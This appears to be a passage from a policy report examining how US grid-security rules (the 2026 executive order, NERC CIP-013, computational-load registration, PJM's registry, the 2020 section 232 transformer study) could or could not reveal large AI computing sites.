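An anti-evasion clause prohibits any transaction that evades or avoids the order's requirements, and any conspiracy to violate them. Stoel Rives notes that the clause follows IEEPA's penalty provision, so the fines and prison terms that backed the 2020 ban apply here too. Relabelling a Chinese transformer or routing it through a third country would therefore be risky. But if a developer splits a large campus into fifty small sites to hide the computing, and those sites use no prohibited equipment, the clause does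 not apply because the developer has not evaded any of the order's requirements.

The order also requires the Secretary to identify equipment in the system that comes from Covered Foreign Entities and poses one of the listed risks, and to recommend to the President ways to "identify, inventory, isolate, monitor, or replace" it. He must do this "as soon as practicable", with no fixed date and no duty to publish. Even if the President accepts the advice and someone builds an inventory, it would list only risky equipment from targeted suppliers, so it would not include a German transformer feeding the largest AI cluster in the country.

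### A customer-owned substation at 138 kilovolts

The order covers equipment at a data centre only if the equipment meets a definition with several parts. As in the 2020 order, it must be used in the substations, control rooms or power stations of the bulk-power system, which does not include local distribution. It must also be "foreign-produced", which excludes articles made or assembled in the United States. The definition's closing sentence excludes items that are not on its list or that have wider uses.

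In the earlier example of a 300-megawatt campus, the developer owns a substation with five 100 MVA transformers on a 138-kilovolt line. As in 2020, the order covers the line and lists substation transformers, but it is unclear whether a substation serving one customer is "necessary for operating" the transmission network or any portion of it.

Whether the order covers a campus's substation equipment may depend on the wiring. If the line is a spur that ends at the campus, the network can run without the substation. But utilities often route a transmission line through a customer's substation and out again, so electricity for other customers crosses the high-voltage circuit breakers, and the operator needs them to run that part of the network. The five transformers still serve only the campus. A careful reader could therefore conclude that the order covers the breakers but not the transformers,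 which are the better clue to the size of the site.

Lawyers disagree about how far the order applies to data centres. Stoel Rives puts data-centre operators "inside the same regime" as transmission owners and generators. McGuireWoods says that equipment for the grid connection may be covered to the extent that it forms part of the bulk-power system or operates within it, but that the order does not broadly regulate the electrical equipment inside a data centre. The National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) predicts that the line between local distribution and transmission-connected sites for large loads will be a central issue in the rulemaking. McGuireWoods's reading fits the order's text better, but the department has more reason than in 2020 to include data centres, because the President cited them when he declared the emergency.

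If the department does include the substation, the result still depends on where the transformers come from.

| Origin of the five transformers | Position under the order |
|---|---|
| Chinese factory | The Secretary can block the purchase if he finds one of the listed risks |
| South Korean factory, with no parts or services from targeted countries | Outside the prohibition unless the Secretary designates the maker or South Korea |
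| South Korean factory, with a critical component from China | The Secretary can block the purchase if he finds one of the listed risks |
| American factory, with Chinese parts | Lawyers read the text differently |
| American factory, with no foreign parts | Outside the prohibition |

The disagreement over American assembly comes from two conflicting clauses. The prohibition applies to equipment "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States". Stoel Rives reads this to mean that a transformer assembled in an American factory is outside the ban even if its parts are Chinese, since the order sets no minimum share of American content. Mondaq's *Executive Order 14421* (2026) relies on the finding about origin, which extends to critical components, and tells companies to consider where the parts come from regardless of the country of final production. Stoel Rives's reading fits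 the text better, because the Secretary's findings matter only for transactions in foreign-produced equipment. But it warns clients against basing a purchasing strategy on this reading, since the department may close the gap. The American factory might also face a problem when it imports the Chinese parts.

### Generators, batteries and UPS beside a data hall

A campus of this size might install a hundred or more diesel generators of about 3 megawatts each. The order lists "backup generators", as the 2020 order did, and adds "small generators". But coverage still depends on where the equipment is used. The order covers a generator that keeps the controls running at a transmission substation, and almost certainly still excludes an identical one beside a data hall.

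That could change if the developer builds a gas-fired plant on site and sells surplus power. The order counts electricity from generation that the system needs for reliability, and Stoel Rives notes that the 2020 order referred to transmission reliability, which is narrower. A plant that the grid operator relies on during a shortage would be a power station in the ordinary sense, even if it mostly powers computers for the rest of the year. A large battery that supports the grid on hot afternoons could have the same effect.

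The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) is the hardest item to classify. The order's list includes "uninterruptible power supply systems supporting critical infrastructure", with no minimum voltage or connection size. Stoel Rives says the text alone cannot resolve whether this covers a UPS on the customer's side of the meter. The argument for covering it is that the words "supporting critical infrastructure" would add little if the order meant only the UPS in a substation, which supports critical infrastructure by definition. The argument against, which seems stronger, is that the sentence begins by requiring the equipment to be in a substation or power station, and a UPS in a data hall is in neither.

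The exclusion for items with broader uses makes this less clear. The 2020 order excluded items that were unlisted and had broader applications. The new order replaces "and" with "or", so a listed item might also be excluded because it has other uses. Steelworks use large transformers, for example, and hospitals use UPS. But the exclusion applies only where the broader use is "unrelated to the national security concerns identified in this order", and one of those concerns is how dependent data centres have become on the grid. A department could cite that phrase to justify covering data-centre UPS, or it could argue for a narrow rule on the grounds that the listed dangers all threaten the bulk-power system, while a faulty UPS in a computer hall mostly threatens the computers.

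### The September request for information

The department's first step towards rules was a request for information on 9 September 2026, under docket DOE-HQ-2026-1123. It gave the public until 9 October to comment. The Department of Energy's *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) announced a public briefing on 16 September and gave "improving situational awareness" as one of the aims. McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) sets out the eight subjects:

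- scope, definitions and covered transactions
- Covered Foreign Entities and supply-chain risk
- risk evaluation and the review of transactions
- existing equipment and mitigation
- licensing, mitigation measures and prequalification
- American manufacturing, secure replacements and federal procurement
- economic and regulatory analysis
- implementation, information sharing and other matters

Question D-1, on existing equipment, is the most useful one for anyone hoping for an inventory. According to Miller's summary, the department asks which data fields owners keep: the manufacturer, the country of manufacture, the firmware version, the remote-access routes, whether the maker still supports the equipment, and how long a replacement would take. The department also asks what is commonly missing and how to estimate the origin when nobody recorded it, so it evidently expects gaps. These fields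 would help an engineer looking for vulnerable equipment, but they don't include the customer the transformer supplies or the size of that customer's load.

Question D-4 is about checking that mitigation measures keep working, including through reports from owners. Under the last of the eight subjects, commenters can propose data standards and model contracts. A commenter who wanted a common format for purchase records, including the site and the end user, could naturally suggest it under either.

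The department's questions about tracing are mostly about where equipment comes from. According to Steptoe's *DOE Seeks Comments On Foreign Power Equipment Restrictions Under Trump Executive Order* (2026), the department wants to know how far back companies can trace ownership, manufacturing location and the source of software. It also asks about bills of materials and about white-labelling, where one company sells another's product under its own brand. The summaries by McGuireWoods, Steptoe and Miller include no question about who buys equipment or what the electricity will run, though they may have left one out. The closest topic is risk evaluation. The department seeks criteria for judging how critical a piece of equipment is to the system, which an official can hardly judge without knowing what the equipment supplies.

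The department invited responses from utilities, manufacturers, construction contractors, distributors, investors and insurers, among others. Neither McGuireWoods' list nor Miller's names data-centre operators, though cloud companies appear as providers of digital services to the grid. A company such as Microsoft could respond in that role and also as a large owner of substations, but judging by the list, the department seems to have been thinking of cloud companies mainly as suppliers.

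### What companies told the department

Manufacturers were the first to react. The day after the signing, Walton (2026), in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, reported that grid-equipment makers wanted more clarity, especially on software and digital products whose country of origin is hard to determine. The firmware in a transformer's monitor, for example, may contain code from a dozen countries, while the tank can be traced to a factory through its shipping document.

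The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents nuclear power companies, sent the department a letter urging it to respect existing regulations and keep supply chains resilient. Targeted News Service reported the letter on 24 October. Nuclear operators already answer to a federal safety regulator, so a second set of equipment rules could duplicate or conflict with the first.

The broadest objection is to using nationality as a test. Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reported on 4 November that companies and other interested parties supported the aim of securing the grid. They objected that geography is the wrong basis for restrictions, that the department should look at function and capability, and that the present approach threatens investment. There is a good engineering case for this. A sealed Chinese transformer with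 no network connection gives an attacker little to exploit once it has passed its tests, while a badly secured controller from an allied country may be open to anyone. The counterargument is that a government can compel companies under its jurisdiction to help it, and no test of the equipment can rule out a malicious software update later. A nationality test also addresses the risk that supplies stop, which does not depend on how a device functions.

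A test based on function probably would not bring the rules closer to recording end use, which is what an AI monitor would want. In this debate, "function" means what the device can do, such as opening a breaker on a remote command. The department could classify every transformer in the country on that basis without learning which ones supply computers.

Buyers may start avoiding some suppliers before the department specifies which equipment the order covers. Jones Day's *Federal Actions Banning Foreign Grid Equipment Cause Uncertainty for Energy Infrastructure Projects* (2026) predicts uncertainty and possible delays for utilities and developers until then. A National Law Review (2026) article on the order's legal basis predicts that cautious utilities, lenders and insurers will avoid any supplier the rules could conceivably cover, which would shut out more companies than the department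 does. The article also reports that shares in South Korean equipment makers rose after the order. If American buyers switch to South Korean transformers, more purchases will fall outside the group the department is most likely to examine.

### No rule yet

No proposed or final rule appears to have come out by early December 2026. *Trump's Aug. 26 power-grid emergency order restricts imported bulk-power equipment* (Cohen, about mid-November) described the Secretary's findings as still to come. It cited a department page, last updated on 7 October, which repeats that the order excludes local distribution but doesn't explain where local distribution ends.

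The order sets a 120-day deadline, which falls on 24 December. The National Law Review article on the reissued order calls the new deadlines binding, but Stoel Rives points out that the Secretary must publish rules "as needed", which weakens the requirement. He could issue a short procedural rule in December and leave the hard definitions for later, or decide that he needs only orders and licences. The department missed the 150-day deadline in the 2020 order, which had no such qualification. Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026) describes the September request as the first step of the rulemaking. Less than a month remains, which leaves little time for a proposed rule and a normal comment period, so the department is more likely to issue a rule that takes effect immediately and accept comments afterwards.

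Morgan Lewis' *Bulk Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance* (2026) lists the points to watch as the rules are written: how the department will identify Covered Foreign Entities, run licensing and prequalification, and deal with installed equipment, and whether it will act through individual orders before the rules are complete. For AI monitoring, the licence application form matters most. If it requires applicants to name the site and the customer, the department will collect information that no earlier grid-security procedure in this series required from a private buyer.

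### The separate restrictions on inverters

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, added foreign-produced power inverters to its Covered List on 28 July 2026, a month before the order. An inverter turns direct current from a solar panel or battery into the alternating current that the grid uses. The Covered List names equipment that the FCC considers a national-security risk, and new models of listed equipment cannot get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. The FCC revised its definitions on 20 August.

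The FCC and the Department of Energy therefore apply different tests to the same equipment. Stoel Rives warns that an inverter can be covered by one set of restrictions but not the other, and advises buyers to check both, including for inverters built into storage systems. Data-centre developers have reason to read the FCC's definitions closely, because a UPS also contains an inverter.

The FCC's procedure is a weaker source of records on AI computing than the order. The FCC authorises models of equipment, so a maker applies once for a product it may sell to thousands of customers. The resulting file identifies the maker and the design, but there is no reason for it to list the buyers.

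### The power to demand records

The only reports the 2026 order requires are from the Secretary to the President and Congress, so it does not make private buyers report their purchases. But like the 2020 order, it gives the Secretary the President's IEEPA powers, including the power to demand records. Under 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(2), the President may require any person to keep a full record of a transaction that the act allows him to regulate, and to report complete information about it under oath. He can demand this before, during or after the transaction, and can ask for the contracts and letters themselves. The Treasury already uses this power in enforcing sanctions.

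This power is wider than the order's prohibition, because the foreign interest that IEEPA requires doesn't have to belong to a Covered Foreign Entity. A South Korean manufacturer, for example, has an interest in its contract to supply an American data centre. The Secretary could plausibly require reports on every imported large transformer, arguing that he can't find a hidden Chinese component in a South Korean transformer unless he knows that someone has bought it.

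The power to require information also covers past foreign interests, since the statute includes property in which a foreign country or national "has or has had any interest". The National Law Review article on the reissued order notes that IEEPA lets a president regulate the use of property in which a foreign interest continues, but says it is unresolved whether he can order an American utility to remove equipment that it owns outright. A maintenance contract or remote-access arrangement with the maker might count as a continuing foreign interest. If a transformer has neither, the Secretary might still be able to ask where it is, but not to order its removal.

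The order's prohibition excludes equipment from foreign-owned factories in the United States because Americans assembled it. The foreign parent may still have an interest in the sale, which could perhaps be the basis for a reporting rule. At an American-owned factory, a foreign supplier or lender with a stake in the deal might provide a similar basis.

Earlier in 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA by holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. According to the National Law Review article on the grid order's legal basis, the order is easier to defend than the tariffs were, because it blocks transactions and prohibits imports, which the act expressly allows. The article predicts that any challenge will depend on how broadly the department defines the targeted entities and risks, and on how fairly it treats the vendors and buyers it rules against. The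 act also expressly allows demands for records. The decision suggests that it would be harder to use the act's general language for something Congress did not mention, such as a register of AI computing sites.

Section 1701(b) of the act also allows a president to use these powers only against the threat for which he declared the emergency, which here is the foreign supply of grid equipment. Questions about a transformer's maker, buyer, rating and destination are easy to justify on that basis. A question about the load is reasonably easy to justify, because the harm from a failed transformer depends on what it supplies. It is much harder to justify asking which AI developer will rent the chips, since the answer barely affects whether the transformer is safe. A developer could argue that the department was using a grid emergency to monitor something else.

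Any reporting duty would also depend on the emergency staying in force. The emergency ends on 26 August 2027 unless the president publishes a notice of renewal and sends it to Congress in the ninety days before that date. Large transformers typically take two and a half years to arrive, so one ordered on the day the president signed the executive order would arrive in early 2029. The emergency would have to be renewed twice to still be in force then.

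## FERC's supply-chain standards for utilities

Reliability standards have a permanent basis in law, so they do not lapse when an emergency ends. Congress provided it in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, two years after a blackout cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but can't write one itself. A NERC drafting team, mostly people from the industry, prepares the text, and industry members vote on it. If it passes, NERC's board submits it to FERC, which approves it or sends it back. Companies on NERC's register must then comply with the standards that apply to their role. NERC and six regional bodies audit them and can fine them more than $1 million a day for a violation. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) notes that FERC can also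 enforce the standards on its own.

Section 215 allows only requirements that serve the reliable operation of the bulk-power system. Protection against cyberattacks counts as serving reliability, so NERC can make a utility explain how it chose a supplier. A duty to report which AI developer rents a building's computers would be hard to justify on reliability grounds.

### From Order 829 to Order 912

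CIP-013, one of NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, is the standard that applies most directly to buying equipment. FERC asked for it in Order 829 of July 2016 and gave NERC one year. Energy Central's *FERC orders major changes in CIP-013*, a practitioner's blog post, calls this very fast, because the ballots and comment periods for a new CIP standard usually take a year alone. FERC approved CIP-013 and two companion standards in Order 850 of October 2018. Utilities had 18 months to implement them, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Approves New Cybersecurity Standards for Supply Chain Risk Management*. A second version, CIP-013-2, extended the standard to the systems that control electronic and physical access to a utility's control equipment.

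In September 2024 FERC proposed to tighten these standards, partly because its auditors had found gaps in utilities' plans. It issued the final order, Order 912, on 18 September 2025. The text in the Federal Register requires NERC to set a maximum time between a utility's first risk assessment of a piece of equipment and its installation. A utility that takes longer must assess the equipment again. Utilities must also reassess vendors periodically during a contract, and document and track the risks they find.

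The time limit could matter a lot for large transformers. A utility that assesses a maker when it signs the contract may wait two and a half years for delivery, and the maker's ownership could change in the meantime. At present the utility does not have to reassess the maker before installation. In its comments on the proposal, Amazon Web Services wanted events such as a change of ownership to trigger a reassessment. FERC accepted such triggers but kept a time limit in case none occurred, and left its length to NERC. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Northwest, suggested 36 months where the vendor has not changed. With that limit, many transformers would still arrive before a reassessment was due.

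FERC dropped a proposal to make utilities check that vendors' answers are complete and accurate. Public power companies said they had limited influence over vendors and doubted that they could prove compliance to an auditor. Speakers at a FERC workshop in March 2025 broadly agreed that such a rule was not the best approach, and several preferred a shared library of vendor information. Such a library would not include information about who uses the electricity.

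NERC has until 18 March 2027 to submit the revised standards, and does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 CIP standards, but these do not carry out Order 912. They come from a separate proceeding that began in 2024.

None of these orders bans equipment by country. A utility can buy from a Chinese maker and still comply with CIP-013 if it follows its own plan for assessing the risk. Order 912 also closed an inquiry FERC opened in 2020 into equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other companies. NERC's *FERC Orders/Rules 2024* (2024) records that in October 2024 FERC denied a complaint from Michael Mabee, who compiled the database of Chinese transformers, about Chinese grid equipment.

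### What a utility must do

CIP-013 applies only to computer systems that control the grid and are rated high or medium impact. Utilities rate these systems under a separate standard, according to how much harm their loss or misuse could do. Systems at major control centres are high impact. Systems at a substation are generally medium impact if it operates at 500 kilovolts or more, or if it is well connected and operates at between 200 and 499 kilovolts. Systems at most other substations are low impact and therefore exempt.

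For its high- and medium-impact systems, the utility writes a plan that explains how it will identify and assess security risks when it chooses a vendor or changes from one to another. The plan must also include a process for dealing with six subjects during a purchase:

- how the vendor will report security incidents involving its products
- how the two companies will coordinate their response
- when the vendor will tell the utility to withdraw an employee's access
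- how the vendor will disclose known vulnerabilities
- how the utility will verify that software and updates are genuine and unaltered
- how the two companies will control the vendor's remote access

The utility must follow this process, but the standard does not cover the actual terms of the contract or the vendor's performance. A utility can therefore comply even if a powerful supplier refuses to promise notice of incidents. A senior manager must approve the plan at least every 15 months.

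The companion standards apply after the purchase. CIP-005 requires utilities to be able to see when a vendor is connected remotely and to cut the connection. CIP-010 requires them to prevent and detect unauthorised changes to their systems. In March 2023, FERC used another standard to extend the controls on vendors' remote access to cover low-impact systems (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems*, 2023). That change did not require a CIP-013 plan for low-impact substations.

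### Who sees the plan and the purchase file

The utility keeps the plan and evidence of compliance, normally for three years, and doesn't routinely send either to the government. NERC's regional bodies ask for them during an audit. These bodies audit the main grid operators at least every three years and many other companies less often, with spot checks in between. FERC's staff also run some audits. An auditor may therefore read a purchase file long after the utility signed the contract, and is likely to read only a sample of the files. NERC treats the material as confidential.

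The auditors would be valuable to any monitoring scheme because they understand grid equipment, return for repeat audits and can compare a written plan with actual purchases. The 2020 order's certificates involved no such routine check. But the files are about vendors. They record who owns the maker, how it protects its software and who can log in. A file may identify the substation, because the impact category depends on it, but the utility has no reason to name the substation's customers.

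### One transformer and its electronics

Suppose a utility buys a 600 MVA transformer for a 500-kilovolt substation. Besides the tank, core and windings, the order includes a protective relay, which trips the circuit breakers when it detects a fault, and a monitor that measures gases dissolved in the insulating oil.

A transformer's tank, core and windings account for nearly all its weight and most of its price. They contain no programmable electronics, so CIP-013 does not apply to them, wherever they are made. The standard also would not cover a hidden mechanical defect or the risk that a manufacturer stops supplying parts.

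The relay is a small computer, and an attacker who misused it could disconnect or damage the transformer within seconds. NERC's definition covers programmable devices whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes, so the utility must apply its plan to the relay and its vendor.

The oil monitor is harder to classify. Insulating oil usually deteriorates slowly, so losing the readings for an afternoon would rarely endanger the grid, and the monitor would then fall outside the main definition. But if it shares a protected network with the relay, it is what NERC calls a protected cyber asset, a device that an attacker might use to reach more important ones. Order 912 directs NERC to add these devices to CIP-013, which does not cover them today. The suspect part in the transformer that WAPA diverted to Sandia was reportedly a monitor of this kind.

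By contrast, the five 100 MVA transformers for the 300-megawatt campus on a 138-kilovolt line would probably arrive without a CIP-013 file, whoever owns the campus substation. If the utility owns it, the substation's control systems are probably low impact at most, so CIP-013 does not apply even to the relays. If the developer owns it, the developer is normally not subject to the standards at all. A data-centre company could have CIP duties if it owned a large power station and registered as a generator, but those duties would concern the power station.

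### The disturbances that brought data centres to NERC's attention

NERC became interested in data centres for a different reason. A fault on a transmission line makes the voltage dip until circuit breakers isolate the fault. A data centre's uninterruptible power supply may respond by switching the computers to battery power, which leaves the grid with a sudden surplus of power and pushes up voltage and frequency.

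In July 2024 this kind of event removed about 1,500 MW of data-centre load across 25 substations in Virginia, according to Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). Texas has had more than 25 incidents of between 100 and 450 MW. A larger event occurred on 22 July 2026 in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from Chicago to the East Coast. Load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, according to PJM's review as reported in Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). That drop is equivalent to more than twelve of the example campuses disconnecting at once. PJM brought the system back within limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

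NERC first asked utilities what they were doing about such loads in a September 2025 alert. The answers suggested that computing load could grow exponentially over four years (NERC, 2026) and that companies generally lacked adequate procedures (NERC, *Essential Action to Industry*, 2026). NERC therefore issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on 4 May 2026. It was only the third in NERC's history (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026).

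Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* lists detailed models of each load, system studies, commissioning procedures and high-resolution fault recording among the alert's seven actions. Companies that plan, own or operate the transmission system had to answer 33 questions by 3 August, according to NYSRC's *Recent NERC Action on Large Load Report* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that they faced no penalty for failing to take the actions themselves. The actions concern utilities' procedures, so NERC probably learns more from the answers about how utilities study data centres than about who owns each one.

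### A register of computing companies

Federal rules already require every "user" of the bulk-power system to register, according to Texas RE (2026), the regional body for Texas. In practice, NERC has registered the companies that plan and run the grid. Regulators have generally treated customers' load as an input to their work, according to National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026). But on 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit standards for computational loads, and criteria for registering the companies responsible for them, by 31 December. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

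NERC's drafting proposal defined a computational load as the power demand of information technology equipment such as servers, storage and networking hardware. This definition would distinguish a data centre from a steelworks, which neither the emergency orders nor CIP-013 does, but it would not distinguish AI from cryptocurrency mining or ordinary web hosting.

NERC's April draft covered loads of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts or above. The August revision raised these thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts, according to Texas RE. It counts all of a site's connections together, so a developer could not avoid registration by supplying one campus from several lines. The rule appears to apply whoever owns the substation, so the 300 MW campus would probably qualify, but the same load split among fifty separate 6 MW sites would not.

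The revision also created two kinds of registered company, which NERC (2026) put out for comment on 19 August. Under the definitions that NERC (2026) presented to Texas grid users, a Computational Load Owner owns and maintains the site, and a Computational Load Operator operates it. If a property company owns a data centre, a cloud company runs it and an AI developer rents the chips, the register would probably show the first two. NERC publishes its register, so outsiders might learn which companies own or operate large computing sites. However, the published register lists companies and their roles, not the locations of individual sites.

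Registered companies would supply more detailed information under three proposed standards. Judging by the titles NERC (2026) announced, the standards cover data for modelling the load before it connects, operating data and communications once it runs, and recordings of disturbances. None of the titles refers to equipment purchases, and the proposals do not appear to extend CIP-013 to data centres.

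NERC might have a good reason to ask about the type of computing. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that NERC has observed large power oscillations that occur within seconds. AI training can cause such oscillations when thousands of chips pause together to exchange data. A question about whether a site trains models could therefore meet section 215's reliability test more easily than one about the tenant's name.

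The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). They will bind data-centre companies only if FERC approves them, and not before their implementation dates.

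### Requests to connect to the grid

FERC is also using its powers over transmission service to work on how large customers connect to the grid. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary asked it to consider national rules for loads above 20 MW. States have traditionally overseen these connections, and former FERC chairman Mark Christie called the proposal an unprecedented intrusion on their authority, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE Invokes Rare Authority To Direct FERC To Accelerate Grid Access* (2025).

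On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026) lists speculative and duplicate requests among the problems FERC identified. All six have since filed proposals. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains that the rules will differ between regions. Texas has its own large-load law.

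PJM has gone furthest towards a list of sites. Its Large Load Registry was due to start on 12 October 2026 and requires utilities to report customers that use large amounts of electricity at one site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC allowed the registry but rejected other parts of the plan, which would have influenced whose power utilities cut first in a shortage, because that decision belongs to the states. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that, in a filing of 16 November, PJM proposed to use the registry as a baseline for each site's existing service so that it can study any increase.

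| Procedure | Loads covered | Who supplies the information | What the record would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC registration and standards (proposed) | Computing sites of 50 MW or more, connected at 100 kilovolts or above | Site owner and operator | Company names, electrical behaviour, operating data |
| Connection rules under FERC's June orders | New commercial or industrial loads of 50 MW or more at one site, above 69 kilovolts | Customer applying for service | Size, location and data for grid studies |
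| PJM's registry | Loads of 50 MW or more at one location, under the November proposal | Utilities | Large customers' sites and existing service |

PJM's registry covers factories as well as data centres, so PJM would need to record the type of load before anyone could use the registry as a list of computing sites. FERC's June definition of a large load also excludes data centres that share a connection with a power station, which FERC handles under separate rules. A data centre that generates all its own power off the grid would probably appear in none of these records, although it may still need large transformers.

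## Government studies of the transformer market and the trade data behind them

Connection files and load registries describe sites that use electricity, but federal information about the transformers themselves comes mostly from market studies and customs records. In 2020, the Commerce Department carried out a large study of whether imports of transformers, and of the steel cores inside them, threatened national security.

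### The section 232 investigation

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Secretary of Commerce first investigates, through the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and has 270 days to report. If the Secretary finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether to agree and how to respond. The legal test is loose. According to the bureau's *The Effect of Imports of Transformers and Transformer Components* (2020), either the quantity of imports or the circumstances around them can justify a finding, and national security includes the welfare of industries essential to the economy.

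Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross opened this investigation on 11 May 2020, ten days after Trump signed the 2020 order. Members of Congress, transformer makers and a steelmaker had pressed for it. A transformer's core is made of thin sheets called laminations, usually cut from grain-oriented electrical steel. Since 2018 the United States had charged a 25 per cent tariff on this steel from most countries, but laminations and finished cores entered free of duty. A company could therefore cut foreign steel in Canada or Mexico and ship the pieces to an American transformer factory without paying the tariff. AK Steel, the only American producer of this steel, was losing money on it. The chief executive of its parent company, Cleveland-Cliffs, said he might close both plants that made it.

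### What companies had to disclose

The bureau held no public hearing because of the pandemic. Instead it sent a compulsory survey to 87 companies or divisions of companies that made or distributed electrical steel, cores or transformers. A company that ignored the survey risked a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's questionnaire, *Section 232 Investigation into Imports of Electrical Steel and Transformer-Related Products* (2020). The bureau issued the survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government direct industry towards national defence. The government later used the same act to seek reports from AI developers.

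Companies had to name every owner with a stake of at least 5 per cent and list their American factories. For each product, they reported each factory's annual output from 2015 to 2019, its capacity, the share of capacity it had to use to stay profitable, and sales at home and abroad. The form also covered suppliers, finances, employment and support for critical infrastructure.

The form also had a section on customers and exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement* (2020), which justified the survey to the White House budget office, lists customer data among the company-level information that the bureau could not otherwise obtain. But the form defines a customer as any organisation, inside or outside the responding company, for which the company makes or processes a product containing steel. A lamination maker's customer is a transformer factory, while a transformer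 maker's may be a utility, a contractor or a distributor. A transformer maker could therefore answer the form fully and accurately without knowing whose computers a transformer would power.

The production questions were also too coarse to isolate large transformers. The form's top size class covered all liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA, so a 12 MVA transformer for a small factory and a 600 MVA one for a transmission substation went into the same total.

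Section 705 forbids the government to publish the answers to the questionnaire unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. Companies see only aggregates. The questionnaire's promise not to share the answers covers "any non-government entity", which does not rule out sharing them with other federal agencies.

The survey was quick and cheap. The Bureau of Industry and Security designed it in about a month, budgeted roughly $345,000 for it, and expected each company to spend ten hours on its answers. The bureau seems to have worked from a template, because its fact sheet for the survey still describes a study of the titanium sponge industry. The bureau's notice to companies, *Section 232 Investigation on the Effect of Imports of Laminations*, gave them 30 days to respond.

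That notice went to "select downstream consumers" as well as to the steel and transformer industry. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's general rules for such surveys, a company that claims an exemption because it has nothing to do with a product must show, among other things, that it does not use or procure it. Commerce could therefore probably send a transformer survey to a data-centre developer. But the 2020 survey covered the health of an industry and was conducted only once, so a developer that ordered its transformers a month after the deadline would have had nothing to report.

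### What the investigation found

Ross found that imports of laminations, cores and large power transformers (100 MVA and above) threatened national security. He found no such threat from imports of smaller transformers because American factories made enough of them, although those factories depended heavily on imported cores.

| Product | Share imported, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Large power transformers | Over 80% |
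| Laminations | 88% |
| Wound cores, often used in smaller transformers | About 75% |
| Stacked cores, typical of larger transformers | 54% |
| Liquid-filled transformers below 100 MVA | Under 25% |

The figures for laminations and cores are shares of what the surveyed companies bought. Imports of cores rose from $22 million in 2015 to $167 million in 2019, and more than 95 per cent of them came from Canada and Mexico, neither of which makes the steel used in them. Mexico was also the leading foreign source of large power transformers.

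American factories that made large transformers were using less than 40 per cent of their capacity. The study counts six companies making them in its summary but five in its findings. The largest was Hyundai, a South Korean company with a factory in Alabama, so domestic supply was partly foreign-owned. If these factories met just under 20 per cent of demand while using just under 40 per cent of their capacity, they could have met about half of demand at full output.

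In 2019, domestic factories sat idle while imports were heavy, which suggests that buyers could get large transformers more cheaply abroad. The market has since changed, with buyers in 2026 waiting years for delivery, so the 80 per cent figure may no longer hold.

Many companies disputed the bureau's account of the steel trade. Critics, including a coalition of core makers, blamed AK Steel's troubles on high costs and old equipment. They pointed out that the US International Trade Commission had found in 2014 that imports of the steel were not injuring American producers. The Mexican government counted 18 transformer manufacturers against the investigation and two in favour, with no electric company supporting it. These objections were mostly about tariffs and their effect on cores, and cast little doubt on the finding that the United States imported most of its large transformers.

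### No action on the findings

The bureau finished the report on 15 October 2020. It listed seven options, five of them mainly about steel and cores: negotiations with Canada and Mexico, tariffs, subsidies, a stockpile, and moving cores into the tariff category for steel. The other two were a rule requiring federal agencies to buy American-made transformers and a working group to look for other options. The bureau doubted that the purchasing rule would have much effect, because utilities buy most transformers.

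Trump's 90 days to act ended around mid-January 2021. He had decided in November to exempt Mexico from any measures, and he took no action before the deadline, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Releases Electrical Transformers Section 232 National Security Report* (2021). The Bureau of Industry and Security first made the report public in July 2021, when it posted it online, according to its *Publication of a Report on the Effect of Imports of Transformers*. Senators from the states where AK Steel makes the steel then urged the Biden administration to revisit the findings, in a letter reproduced by the voter-information site Vote Smart.

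The Congressional Research Service wrote in April 2026 that the findings had still led to no trade action. Cores and laminations did become subject to a tariff by another route in August 2025, when Commerce added them to the products covered by the 50 per cent tariff on steel.

### The reviews of 2022 and 2026

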